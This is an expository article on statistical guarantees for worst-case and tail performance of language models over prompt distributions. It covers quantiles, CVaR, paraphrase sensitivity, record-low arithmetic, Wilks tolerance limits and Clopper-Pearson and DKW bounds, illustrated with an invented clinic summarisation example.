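# Statistical guarantees on worst-case and tail performance over prompt distributions

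## Prompts, losses and the populations they are drawn from

A large language model generates text in reply to a text input, called a prompt. The quality of its replies varies from prompt to prompt, and evaluators usually summarize it with an average score. A statistical guarantee on tail or worst-case performance is an upper limit on how bad the replies get for a stated share of prompts. Evaluators calculate this limit from a finite sample and state the chance that it is false. The techniques come from statistics, and much of the vocabulary comes from finance, where investors want to know how much they could lose on a bad day. A limit that holds for one population of prompts may fail for another, so a guarantee means little unless it specifies the population.

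Suppose a clinic uses a language model to shorten each patient's written question to one sentence that a doctor can read quickly. The clinic and its numbers are invented, but *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on this task with real patients' questions. Each patient's message is a query. The clinic's developer also writes a system prompt, a fixed text that the software adds to every query, such as "Summarise this question for a doctor and keep all drug names."

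The clinic needs a number for how good a summary is. A common choice is ROUGE, which compares the summary with one that a person wrote and gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Guarantees conventionally use a loss instead, which measures how bad one response is, usually from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). A score of r becomes a loss of 1 − r, so the 5% quantile of scores in one paper can describe the same prompts as the 95% quantile of losses in another.

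Any flaw in the loss carries over to the guarantee. Zollo and colleagues themselves caution that ROUGE is a poor measure of quality. Using a second model to grade the summaries is also a problem, because graders disagree. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that differences among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score on the AILuminate safety benchmark.

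### Three sources of variation

The clinic's losses vary partly because its queries vary. A request for a repeat prescription is easier to summarise than three paragraphs about a dizzy spell, two drugs and a worried daughter.

Phrasing also matters. A phrasing is one of several wordings of a request or instruction that mean the same thing. The patient and the developer each choose one, usually without thinking about the alternatives.

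The model's output also varies. A model builds its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely piece ("greedy decoding"), but replies to the same prompt often still differ. Messing cites work in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy at temperature zero. *Dating the Model* (2026) traces further instability to the current date, which some systems insert into the system prompt without showing it, so a supposedly fixed prompt changes from day to day.

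Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, split the variance of right and wrong answers into the variance between questions, after averaging each question over its altered versions, and the average variance within a question across those versions. The alterations included typos, stray characters, added personas and paraphrases. For some models, the within-question part was as much as half of the total. They ran each prompt only once, so this part also includes any randomness from sampling the outputs and is therefore an upper bound on the effect of phrasing.

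Messing found a far smaller effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants, and phrasing explained 2.7% of the variance, while the choice of questions explained about 80%. The two results are compatible because Romanou and colleagues changed prompts more heavily and looked at single answers, while Messing reworded prompts mildly and looked at the error in a benchmark average, where many flipped answers cancel out.

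Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observed this cancellation directly in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy on paraphrases stayed within 7.3 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and usually within five. Yet up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. In one case, replacing a model's original answers with a majority vote over paraphrases left its accuracy unchanged, although the vote differed from the original answer on 23% of the questions.

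How much the prompt matters also depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of outputs. They explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, while repeated sampling from the same model explained 34%. A clinic that runs each prompt only once therefore cannot tell whether a bad output is due to the phrasing or to random variation in sampling.

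### What "the worst prompt" can mean

Suppose the clinic tries three wordings of its system prompt on three queries and records these losses:

| System prompt | Dosage query | Rash query | Test-result query | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Wording B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Wording C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

System prompt C has the highest average loss, at 0.40. The worst wording for a single query depends on the query. It is B for the dosage query, A for the rash query and C for the test-result query, and these three losses average 0.63. If the clinic has already chosen wording A, its worst prompt is the rash query, with a loss of 0.6.

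The literature uses all of these. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) use row averages in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*. They compute the average benchmark score for each of 100 prompt templates (fixed wordings with a slot for the question), then look at the distribution of these averages. They interpret the 5% quantile as the score a user with no skill at writing prompts might get.

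Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, take the worst score in each column, which is the model's lowest score across the phrasings of one request. They reworded whole user requests, with ten paraphrases of each, so the third paraphrase of one request does not correspond to the third paraphrase of another, and there are no shared rows to average along. Llama-2-70B-chat, now long out of date, had an average win rate of 29% against a GPT-4 reference model, but only 9% when they counted just the phrasing of each request on which it did worst. Faghih and colleagues do much the same for right-or-wrong answers, counting a question as reliably solved only if the model gets every phrasing right.

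The average of the worst losses in each column is never lower than the worst row average, and it is often much higher. Two papers may therefore report very different figures for "worst-prompt performance" without contradicting each other. Prompt Risk Control, a method for choosing a system prompt under a certified bound, concerns a different quantity, the spread of losses over queries for a fixed system prompt.

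### Summarising a list of losses

The clinic now fixes its system prompt, runs 20 queries and sorts the losses:

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.31, 0.60, 0.90

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.40 divided by 20 | 0.17 |
| 50% quantile (median) | 10th smallest | 0.09 |
| 90% quantile | 18th smallest | 0.31 |
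| 95% quantile | 19th smallest | 0.60 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | average of the two largest | 0.75 |
| Worst loss | the largest | 0.90 |

A quantile, called value at risk in finance, is the loss that a stated share of prompts does not exceed. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, define the quantile at level p as the smallest x for which F(x), the share of prompts with a loss of at most x, is at least p. Eighteen of the 20 losses, or 90%, are 0.31 or less, so the 90% quantile is 0.31.

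Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of prompts, so β is 0.9 for the worst 10%. Formally, it is the integral of the loss quantiles from level β to 1, divided by 1 − β.

A quantile marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that point are, whereas CVaR does. If the worst summary had omitted a drug allergy and earned a loss of 1.00 instead of 0.90, the CVaR would be 0.80 instead of 0.75, but all three quantiles in the table would be unchanged.

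The mean hides the tail more thoroughly. Suppose a rival system prompt gives ten losses of 0.15 and ten of 0.21. Its mean is 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 above, so a clinic that compares averages would reject it. But its worst tenth averages 0.21, compared with 0.75 for the earlier prompt. The earlier prompt has the lower mean because its eighteen decent summaries offset two dreadful ones, which doesn't help the patients whose summaries were dreadful.

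The true worst case is the highest loss (or lowest score) over all the prompts in question, including those not tried. If the clinic only ever faces these 20 queries and the model always gives the same reply to each, the true worst case is 0.90. If the 20 are a sample from a larger population, 0.90 is only the worst observed loss, and the true worst case is between 0.90 and 1.

### Prompt universes and prompt distributions

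The prompt universe is the full set of prompts that a claim covers. A prompt distribution is a universe together with the probability of drawing each prompt. The mean, quantiles and CVaR depend on those probabilities, but the true worst case depends only on which prompts are in the universe.

A universe of prompts can be a fixed list, such as the 100 equally weighted templates used by Maia Polo and colleagues. Anyone with enough computing time can evaluate the whole list, and Maia Polo and colleagues designed their method to save most of that time.

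The population of prompts can also be whatever a paraphrasing model produces. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a fixed instruction to generate a set number of rewrites that keep the meaning, then discards any that add or drop a requirement. Faghih and colleagues filter more strictly. They drop paraphrases that share too many words with the original, have a language model judge whether both versions request exactly the same information, and use a separate model to check that each version implies the other. Nobody can list every prompt in such a population, but anyone with the same model, instruction, temperature and filter can sample from it again. The paraphrasing model and the filter determine how likely each wording is, and those probabilities needn't resemble the ones for real users, such as anxious patients typing on a phone.

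The clinic probably cares most about user traffic, such as all the questions that arrive in a month. Common complaints are more probable in this population than rare ones because patients ask about them more often. But the clinic only has records of past months, and the mix of questions may be different in future months. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose mix of flu and heat exhaustion changes with the season.

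Even with a fixed test set, evaluators must choose which population of questions their results describe. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The error bars for generalized accuracy are larger because the questions are then treated as a sample. Some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

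### Drawing the sample

Most guarantees require queries to be drawn independently from the same prompt distribution, so that knowing one gives no information about the next. Some need only exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the draws does not depend on their order. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) calls the index "immaterial". Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeable draws also share one distribution but can be dependent, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes.

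Suppose a coin toss decides whether the clinic is in a flu week, and questions within any week are independent. If we don't know which kind of week it is, one question about fever makes the next more likely to be about fever, so the questions are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because their order makes no difference to their joint probability. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk point out in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) that averaging several distributions preserves exchangeability but usually destroys independence. A log that begins in flu season and ends in a heatwave isn't even exchangeable, since early questions differ systematically from late ones.

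It is easy to miscount the draws. If the clinic writes ten phrasings of each of its 20 queries, it has 200 losses but only 20 independent queries. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that the unit to count depends on the claim, so a claim about new questions requires holding out whole questions or templates rather than individual responses at random.

Extra queries do not make up for a lack of phrasings either. In Messing's model, leaving out the terms for graders, temperature and repeated runs, the variance of the average is

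(query variance ÷ N) + (phrasing variance ÷ V) + (interaction variance ÷ NV)

for N queries and V phrasings. With a single phrasing the middle term never shrinks, however many queries the clinic collects. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals that ignored this contained the right answer less and less often as N grew.

### Estimates, bounds and guarantees for everyone

If the 20 losses are independent draws from the clinic's traffic, their mean of 0.17 is a point estimate of the mean loss over all traffic, with no guarantee of how close it is. A confidence bound adds a margin to allow for an unlucky sample. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)), where n is the number of draws and δ is the failure level.

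The failure level δ is the accepted probability that the calibration sample (the prompts and losses used to compute the bound) yields a false bound. With δ at 0.05 and 20 draws, the margin is 0.27, so the clinic can state that its true mean loss is at most 0.44. With 500 draws and the same average, the bound would fall to about 0.22. The 5% limits how often the procedure fails over repeated samples. If many clinics with the same traffic each drew their own sample, at most about one in twenty would publish a false bound, and none could tell from its own data whether its bound was false. The formula is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for any shape of loss distribution, provided the draws are sound.

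A bound on a mean or a quantile does not guarantee anything for a particular patient. "At least 95% of queries have a loss of 0.6 or less" places no limit on the loss for up to one query in twenty, and Zollo and colleagues warn readers not to take their bounds as covering each individual. A guarantee over every member of a set is stronger, because it means that no query in the universe, however rare, has a loss above the limit. The clinic can get such a guarantee for a short fixed list by testing every case. For example, it can run 100 templates on 20 stored questions, using a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and take the largest of the 2,000 losses. This guarantee needs no failure level. The clinic cannot use this method for questions that patients have not yet written.

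## Why the worst observed score keeps falling as more phrasings are tried

Nobody can list every way of wording a request, so an evaluator looking for the worst phrasing has to test a limited set and report the lowest score. That score depends heavily on how many phrasings the evaluator tried, mostly because adding a phrasing can lower the minimum but can't raise it.

### Eleven wordings of each request

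Counting the original, Cao and colleagues had eleven wordings of each request, which they scored on a scale where 50 means as good as the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo. To check whether ten paraphrases were enough, they worked out what they would have found with fewer. For each request they took every possible subset of k wordings (330 subsets when k is 4), noted the lowest score in each subset and averaged those lows. Then they averaged over requests. These are the results for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023:

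| Wordings tried (k) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worst score | 29.18 | 21.01 | 17.48 | 15.40 | 13.95 | 12.85 | 11.19 | 9.93 | 9.38 |

The second wording lowers the worst observed score by 8.17 points, and the eleventh lowers it by 0.55. Cao and colleagues conclude that the score levels off and that ten paraphrases suffice. But the smaller steps are no evidence of a floor, because any score that keeps falling and cannot go below zero must eventually fall in smaller and smaller steps.

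The proportional drops are more informative. Going from one wording to two cuts the score by 28%, from two to four by 27%, and from four to eight by 27%. The cut from five to ten is 29%, slightly more than the 26% from three to six. The proportional decline had therefore not begun to slow by the tenth wording. Estimating how far the score would fall with 20 or 100 wordings requires extrapolation, which depends on assumptions about the tail.

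Cao and colleagues took the minimum separately for each request, so a user would get a score of 9.38 only by using the worst of the eleven wordings every time. The average best score also rises as wordings are added, from 29.18 with one to 54.86 with eleven. The same replies can make the model look slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo or close to useless, depending on whether one reports the best or the worst scores.

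### How often a new low turns up

Suppose an evaluator has tried n phrasings and draws one more in the same way. If no two scores tie, exactly one of the n + 1 phrasings has the lowest score. Because the draws are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be that one, so the new phrasing sets a new low with probability 1/(n + 1). This holds for any model, task or shape of the score distribution.

The first phrasing always counts as a low, the second is a new low with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of record lows in n draws is the sum

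1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which mathematicians call the harmonic number. It is about 2.9 after 10 draws, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000. Every tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.3 new lows, without end.

By the same reasoning, an evaluator who doubles the number of phrasings from n to 2n has an even chance of finding a new low, because the worst of the 2n phrasings is equally likely to be in the first half or the second. The chance is the same whether the evaluator started with ten phrasings or ten thousand. A long stretch without a new low is therefore normal and doesn't mean that the evaluator has found the worst phrasing.

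Ties make new lows rarer. If each phrasing is scored only as right or wrong, the lowest score can drop just once. The argument also fails if the evaluator changes the kind of phrasing partway through. Messing treats prompt variants as exchangeable only if they keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the reasoning level and the scoring method the same. In results from Romanou and colleagues, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst of three types of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, while the worst word-level alteration (such as typos, deleted words or extra spaces) lowered it by 6.5. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the losses were 5.7 and 9.3 points. An evaluator who runs out of paraphrases and turns to typos should therefore expect a new low much sooner than the formula predicts.

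If the universe is a finite list of N phrasings, the worst observed score stops falling once the worst phrasing has been tried. A random sample of n different phrasings includes that phrasing with probability n/N. Trying 10 of the 100 templates of Maia Polo and colleagues gives a 10% chance of finding the worst one, and a 95% chance requires trying 95. For a paraphrasing model, N is unknown and probably enormous, so n/N is of no practical use.

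### The expected minimum of k phrasings

Record counts give the frequency of new lows but not their size. For that, let G(s) be the probability that a randomly drawn phrasing scores above s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the draws are independent, all k phrasings score above s with probability G(s) multiplied by itself k times. The expected lowest score is then

E[lowest of k] = ∫₀¹ G(s)ᵏ ds.

With k = 1, the expected minimum is the ordinary mean. Raising k shrinks G(s)ᵏ wherever G(s) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the expected minimum falls with every extra phrasing unless all phrasings score the same. It approaches the lowest score the prompt distribution can produce, at a speed that depends on the distribution's shape.

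How quickly the expected minimum falls depends on how the scores are distributed, as two invented cases show. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected minimum for k phrasings is 1/(k + 1), which is 0.50 for one phrasing, 0.09 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. If instead one phrasing in a thousand scores 0.2 and all the others score 0.8, the expected minimum is 0.799 for one phrasing, 0.793 for eleven and 0.42 for 1,000. In the second case, an evaluator who stopped at eleven would have seen the curve level off and still overestimated the worst score by 0.6.

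The expected minimum over k phrasings is as well defined as the mean, as long as k is stated. For example, the expected lowest score among ten phrasings from a given paraphrasing model is a fixed property of the model being tested, the task and the prompt distribution, so another laboratory can estimate it. If the phrasings are independent draws, averaging the lowest score over subsets of k phrasings, as Cao and colleagues did, gives an unbiased estimate for any k up to the number of phrasings tried.

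The worst observed score depends on k, the number of phrasings tried, so a score reported without k does not describe the model alone. Nor can it be read as the true worst case, which no curve of worst observed score against k reaches. This makes comparisons between models less reliable. With eleven phrasings each, Llama-2-70B-chat had a worst score of 9.38 and Gemma-1.1-7B had one of 8.73, a difference of 0.65. Testing Llama on nine phrasings instead of eleven would have raised its worst score by 1.15, which is more than the difference between the two models.

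### Noise in the worst observed score

The calculations so far assume each phrasing's score is known exactly, but evaluators can only estimate it. Suppose 50 prompt templates all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and the clinic scores each on a separate set of 100 questions. The standard deviation of each estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The lowest of 50 such estimates falls about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean on average, so the clinic should expect a worst observed score of about 0.71. It should also expect a best score of about 0.89, a gap of 18 percentage points between equally accurate templates.

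The expected worst score falls as more templates are tried, because each one is another chance for an unlucky low score. It is 0.66 with 1,000 equally good templates, and 0.77 with 50 templates and 1,000 questions each.

Sharing questions between templates helps, as does running each question several times, because the variance in scores has two parts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) defines the "data variance" as the variance between questions in the model's expected score, and the "prediction variance" as the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Suppose that, under every template, the model always answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a 50% chance of getting each of the others right. Its accuracy is still 0.80. The data variance is 0.06 and the prediction variance is 0.10, which add up to the 0.16 in the calculation above.

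| Questions | Runs per question | Standard deviation between templates | Expected worst of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each template | 1 | 0.040 | 0.71 |
| Different for each template | 10 | 0.026 | 0.74 |
| Same for all templates | 1 | 0.032 | 0.73 |
| Same for all templates | 10 | 0.010 | 0.78 |

When all 50 templates share the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers every score together, so the data variance does not affect the comparison between templates. It still affects how well the shared questions represent other questions. Repeated runs reduce only the prediction variance. Even with shared questions and ten runs per template, the worst observed score is on average two points too low.

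The clinic can easily check whether the worst-scoring template is really bad by rescoring it on fresh questions. If it were, its score would stay low. In this example, its expected new score is 0.80, because the first low score was due to bad luck.

Noise lowers the worst score more when the evaluator takes the minimum separately for each question, because each score then depends on a single reply. If the same imaginary model answers ten phrasings of every question, its chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand on the 40% of questions where it is guessing. It would be right on every phrasing for only 60% of questions, 20 points below its average accuracy. Ten runs of one phrasing would give the same result, since phrasing has no effect on this model, but the evaluator would probably blame the phrasing.

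### How much of the measured sensitivity is an artefact

Some reported prompt sensitivity comes from faulty scoring. Many benchmarks extract answers with rigid text patterns, or skip the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. A template that elicits correct answers in an unexpected form then gets a low score.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates for each and compared such automatic rules with a judge model that read the replies. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the rules ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template. The standard deviation was 0.28 with the rules and 0.005 with the judge model. For the older Llama-2-7B-chat, the standard deviations were 0.14 and 0.02. Results on template sensitivity from that period are therefore suspect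 if they relied on automatic rules. This is less of a concern for the curve from Cao and colleagues because a judge model compared whole replies, though a judge also adds some noise.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. They take this as evidence that templates matter little, which is fair for average accuracy but much less reassuring for the worst case, because at least one template changed the outcome on the other 27% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, the benchmark with the least agreement, the figure was 48%. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling explains little of this variation, though greedy replies can also vary from run to run.

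The most direct way to separate the effect of phrasing from noise is to compare how much scores vary across paraphrases with how much they vary when the same prompt is repeated. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) does this for models that use images of a task in progress to rate how close it is to fulfilling a written instruction. On 300 combinations of images and instruction, the ratings from ten identical calls had an average standard deviation of 0.09. Across paraphrases of the instruction, it was 0.52, nearly six times as large, so noise can account for only a small part of the paraphrase effect.

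Systems that search the web need such a baseline even more, because search results can change between two identical requests. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) measures one for shopping advice from gpt-5.4-mini and claude-sonnet-4-6, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The study ran 50 prompts 30 times in each of the four set-ups, a total of 6,000 runs in a single day, and measured how much the recommendations, the names mentioned and the websites retrieved overlapped between runs. The overlap was lower between paraphrases than between these identical reruns, so phrasing had an effect beyond the normal variation between reruns.

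### Right on every phrasing

Strict accuracy is the share of questions that a model gets right on every phrasing. When answers are scored as right or wrong, it equals the average of each question's lowest score across phrasings, so it too can fall but not rise as an evaluator adds phrasings.

Faghih and colleagues measured it with deterministic decoding. Their results include GPT-4.1, released in 2025, and Qwen-3 32B, an open-weight model that they ran here in its reasoning mode:

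| Benchmark | GPT-4.1, original wording | GPT-4.1, strict | Qwen-3 32B, original wording | Qwen-3 32B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | 25.0% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 58.5% | 81.8% | 69.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 70.0% | 95.4% | 71.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 84.6% | 100% | 93.6% |

The drop on GSM8K is striking because both models seem to have nearly mastered it, but some drop is inevitable if a model gets a question right under some phrasings and wrong under others. If q is the chance that the model answers a random phrasing of a question correctly, it answers all k independent phrasings correctly with probability qᵏ, and expected strict accuracy is the average of qᵏ over questions. Two models with the same average accuracy of 90% can therefore have very different strict accuracy.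 A model with q = 0.9 on every question has a strict accuracy of 35% over ten phrasings. A model that always gets 90% of the questions right and always fails the rest has a strict accuracy of 90% for any number of phrasings.

GPT-4.1 falls between these extremes on GSM8K. Its accuracy averaged 89.7% over all wordings, which included the original and about 8.4 paraphrases per question. If errors were independent at that rate, strict accuracy would be roughly 40%. Faghih and colleagues measured 70%, so the failures are concentrated in a minority of questions.

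The same pattern appears in *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026), which tested whether nine models could judge mathematical statements as true or false. The statements came from 103 theorems with computer-checked formal versions, each reworded in up to eight ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 86% of the wordings but on every wording for only half of the theorems. For DeepSeek V3 the figures were 96.4% and 82%. The gap between the two models therefore widens from 10 points to 32, but most of the increase comes from compounding rather than from a difference in robustness, since six independent answers at those rates would all be correct 40% and 80% of the time. Thomas and Thomas reach the same conclusion. Across the models, the share of theorems with every wording answered correctly was about nine points higher than independent errors would produce, again because failures cluster on particular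 theorems.

One comparison used only the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording, to separate robustness from general ability. Rewording changed the answer on 41.9% of them for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 4.7% for DeepSeek V3. This is much better evidence that the two models differ in sensitivity to phrasing, because both start from a perfect score on the same theorems.

A report of strict accuracy also needs to state the number of phrasings. Faghih and colleagues discard paraphrases that fail their checks, so the number left varies by question, and a question with few paraphrases is easier to get entirely right. When they required a second judge model to approve each paraphrase, the average number on GSM8K fell from 8.4 to 7.3 or 4.4, depending on the judge. Strict accuracy would be higher after the tougher filter partly because it would cover fewer phrasings. Filtering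 still matters because a single paraphrase that changes a question's meaning can cause the whole question to be counted as a failure.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, examined how many different answers models give as phrasings are added. They generated five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, gave them to 34 models and always took the model's most probable answer. Across the original wording and its five paraphrases, models gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of questions on average, depending on the benchmark. They gave three different answers to between 1.6% and 4.8%, and all four to fewer than 1%.

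Adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers a model has already given to a question, so the share of questions with a single consistent answer can only fall or stay the same. Lunardi and colleagues found that this share fell with each added paraphrase. They take the decline as a sign that paraphrasing increasingly confuses the models, and as support for the quality of their paraphrases. The direction of the change proves neither, since only the size of the decline depends on the models and the paraphrases.

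They also ran a more useful check, adding the paraphrases in reverse order. The curves were nearly identical, and average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. We would expect this if the paraphrases were exchangeable, as the record-low argument requires. Order could have mattered, because the paraphrasing model wrote all five in one numbered list and could have strayed further from the original with each one.

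## What a random sample can and cannot prove

A random sample can't establish how bad the worst possible reply is, because the worst loss found tends to rise as evaluators try more prompts. It can show that replies worse than any in the sample are probably rare. If evaluators draw prompts independently from the same population, the chance that the next prompt produces a higher loss than all n before it is at most 1/(n + 1).

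### The largest loss in the sample

Suppose the clinic draws 59 queries at random from its traffic and the worst summary has a loss of 0.4. The clinic can then state, at a failure level of 5%, that at least 95% of its traffic has a loss of 0.4 or less.

To prove this, let q be the 95% quantile of the loss over all traffic. The clinic's statement is false only if the largest sampled loss is below q, which means that all 59 losses are below q. By the definition of a quantile, each loss is below q with probability at most 0.95. The chance that 59 independent losses all are is therefore at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048. For the 1 − ε quantile and n draws, the same chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than δ once

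n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Quantile | Draws needed, δ = 5% | Draws needed, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A tail with one tenth the probability requires about ten times as many draws, but raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

Samuel Wilks published this kind of calculation in 1941. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wilks, S. S*, the quality-control pioneer Walter Shewhart had asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced parts, and Wilks devised "tolerance limits". These are computed from a sample and enclose a stated share of the population with a stated probability. Wilks used the smallest and largest values in the sample as the limits, and it takes 93 draws for the range between them to cover 95% of the population at δ = 5%.

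Nuclear engineers use the one-sided version when they simulate accidents with randomly drawn inputs. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes its popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) points out that the limit tends to be too high. In one of its tests, the true 95th percentile was 1.645 and the limit from 59 runs was 2.313, about 41% higher. Some excess is unavoidable, because a limit with no margin would fall below the 95% quantile too often. The largest of 59 draws from a continuous distribution lies, on average, at the 98.3% quantile.

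The same formula appeared in robust control, where engineers design controllers for machines whose physical properties they know only roughly. They want to know the worst performance over all possible values of those properties, but computing it exactly is often intractable. *Probabilistic robustness analysis* (Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, 1997) instead draws the values at random and derives how many draws are enough. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) restates the result for the worst sampled performance under the heading "worst-case performance analysis". That heading is misleading, because the theorem limits the probability of worse performance but not how much worse it could be.

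Early versions of the bound assumed a continuous distribution, which rules out ties, but benchmark losses often tie. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008) removed this assumption by proving that ties and jumps in the distribution can only make the bound safer. For example, if a model fails outright on 10% of queries and is perfect on the rest, the 95% quantile of its loss is 1. The largest of 59 sampled losses is below 1 only if all 59 replies are perfect, which has a probability of 0.2%, far below the permitted 5%.

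The probability in these theorems depends on the distribution from which the engineer draws the values. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu argue for the uniform distribution when each uncertain property lies in a known range. Prompts have no comparable default because "uniform over all wordings of this request" has no agreed meaning. The evaluator therefore has to choose a distribution and defend the choice.

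### Counting failures

Many evaluations grade each reply only as acceptable or not. The evaluator then wants an upper bound on the failure rate, the share of the population on which the model fails. The standard one is the Clopper-Pearson bound. After k failures in n independent draws, it is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly δ:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k,

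where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Any higher failure rate would make so few failures less likely than δ. With no failures the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly 3/n at δ = 5%. This is the formula for the largest loss again, solved for the size of the tail.

| Failures in 1,000 draws | Observed rate | Upper bound, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
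| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

Hoeffding's inequality would add 3.9 percentage points to every observed rate in this table because it must hold even for the noisiest possible losses. The Clopper-Pearson calculation instead uses the fact that counts of rare events vary little.

A test that allows no failures rejects many systems that are good enough. If the clinic wants a failure rate below 5% and its model's true rate is 2%, the model has only a 30% chance of answering 59 queries in a row without a failure. Testing 181 queries and allowing up to four failures gives the same guarantee, and the model would pass about 70% of the time.

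The clinic must decide on the number of draws beforehand. If it keeps testing until it gets 59 good replies in a row, it will eventually succeed even with a model that fails on one query in ten. Revising the system and testing again causes a similar problem, because each test is another chance for a bad system to pass by luck. Alamo and colleagues describe a remedy that divides the failure level among the tests. Test number k gets a share of 6/(π²k²), and these shares add up to no more than 1 however many tests there are. The system then needs a clean run of 70 queries to pass the first test, 98 for the second and 114 for the third, with fresh queries each time.

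Clopper-Pearson bounds can also apply to a single prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt, sample many replies and bound the probability of a harmful one. In their example, the model produced no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. The population is the model's possible replies to that prompt at a given temperature, so even a very low bound implies nothing about other prompts or temperatures.

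### Bounding the whole distribution at once

Each bound so far covers one quantity, which the evaluator must choose before seeing the data. If a clinic computes bounds for twenty quantiles and publishes the most flattering one, its chance of error is higher than δ. To avoid this, statisticians bound the entire loss distribution at once.

Let F(x) be the share of the population with a loss of at most x, and Fₙ(x) the same share in a sample of n. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

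F(x) ≥ Fₙ(x) − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) for every x at once,

as long as δ is at most one half. The largest gap between the two curves is called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. Software can compute its exact distribution, which gives a very slightly smaller margin.

With 1,000 draws and δ = 5%, the inequality's margin is 0.039. Fₙ equals 1 at the largest sampled loss, so the evaluator can conclude only that F is at least 0.961 there. The inequality therefore gives no upper bound on any quantile above 96.1%. Without the inequality, the largest sampled loss is itself an upper bound on the 99.7% quantile, with the same confidence.

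| Quantile | Draws needed, largest loss alone | Draws needed, DKW |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 600 |
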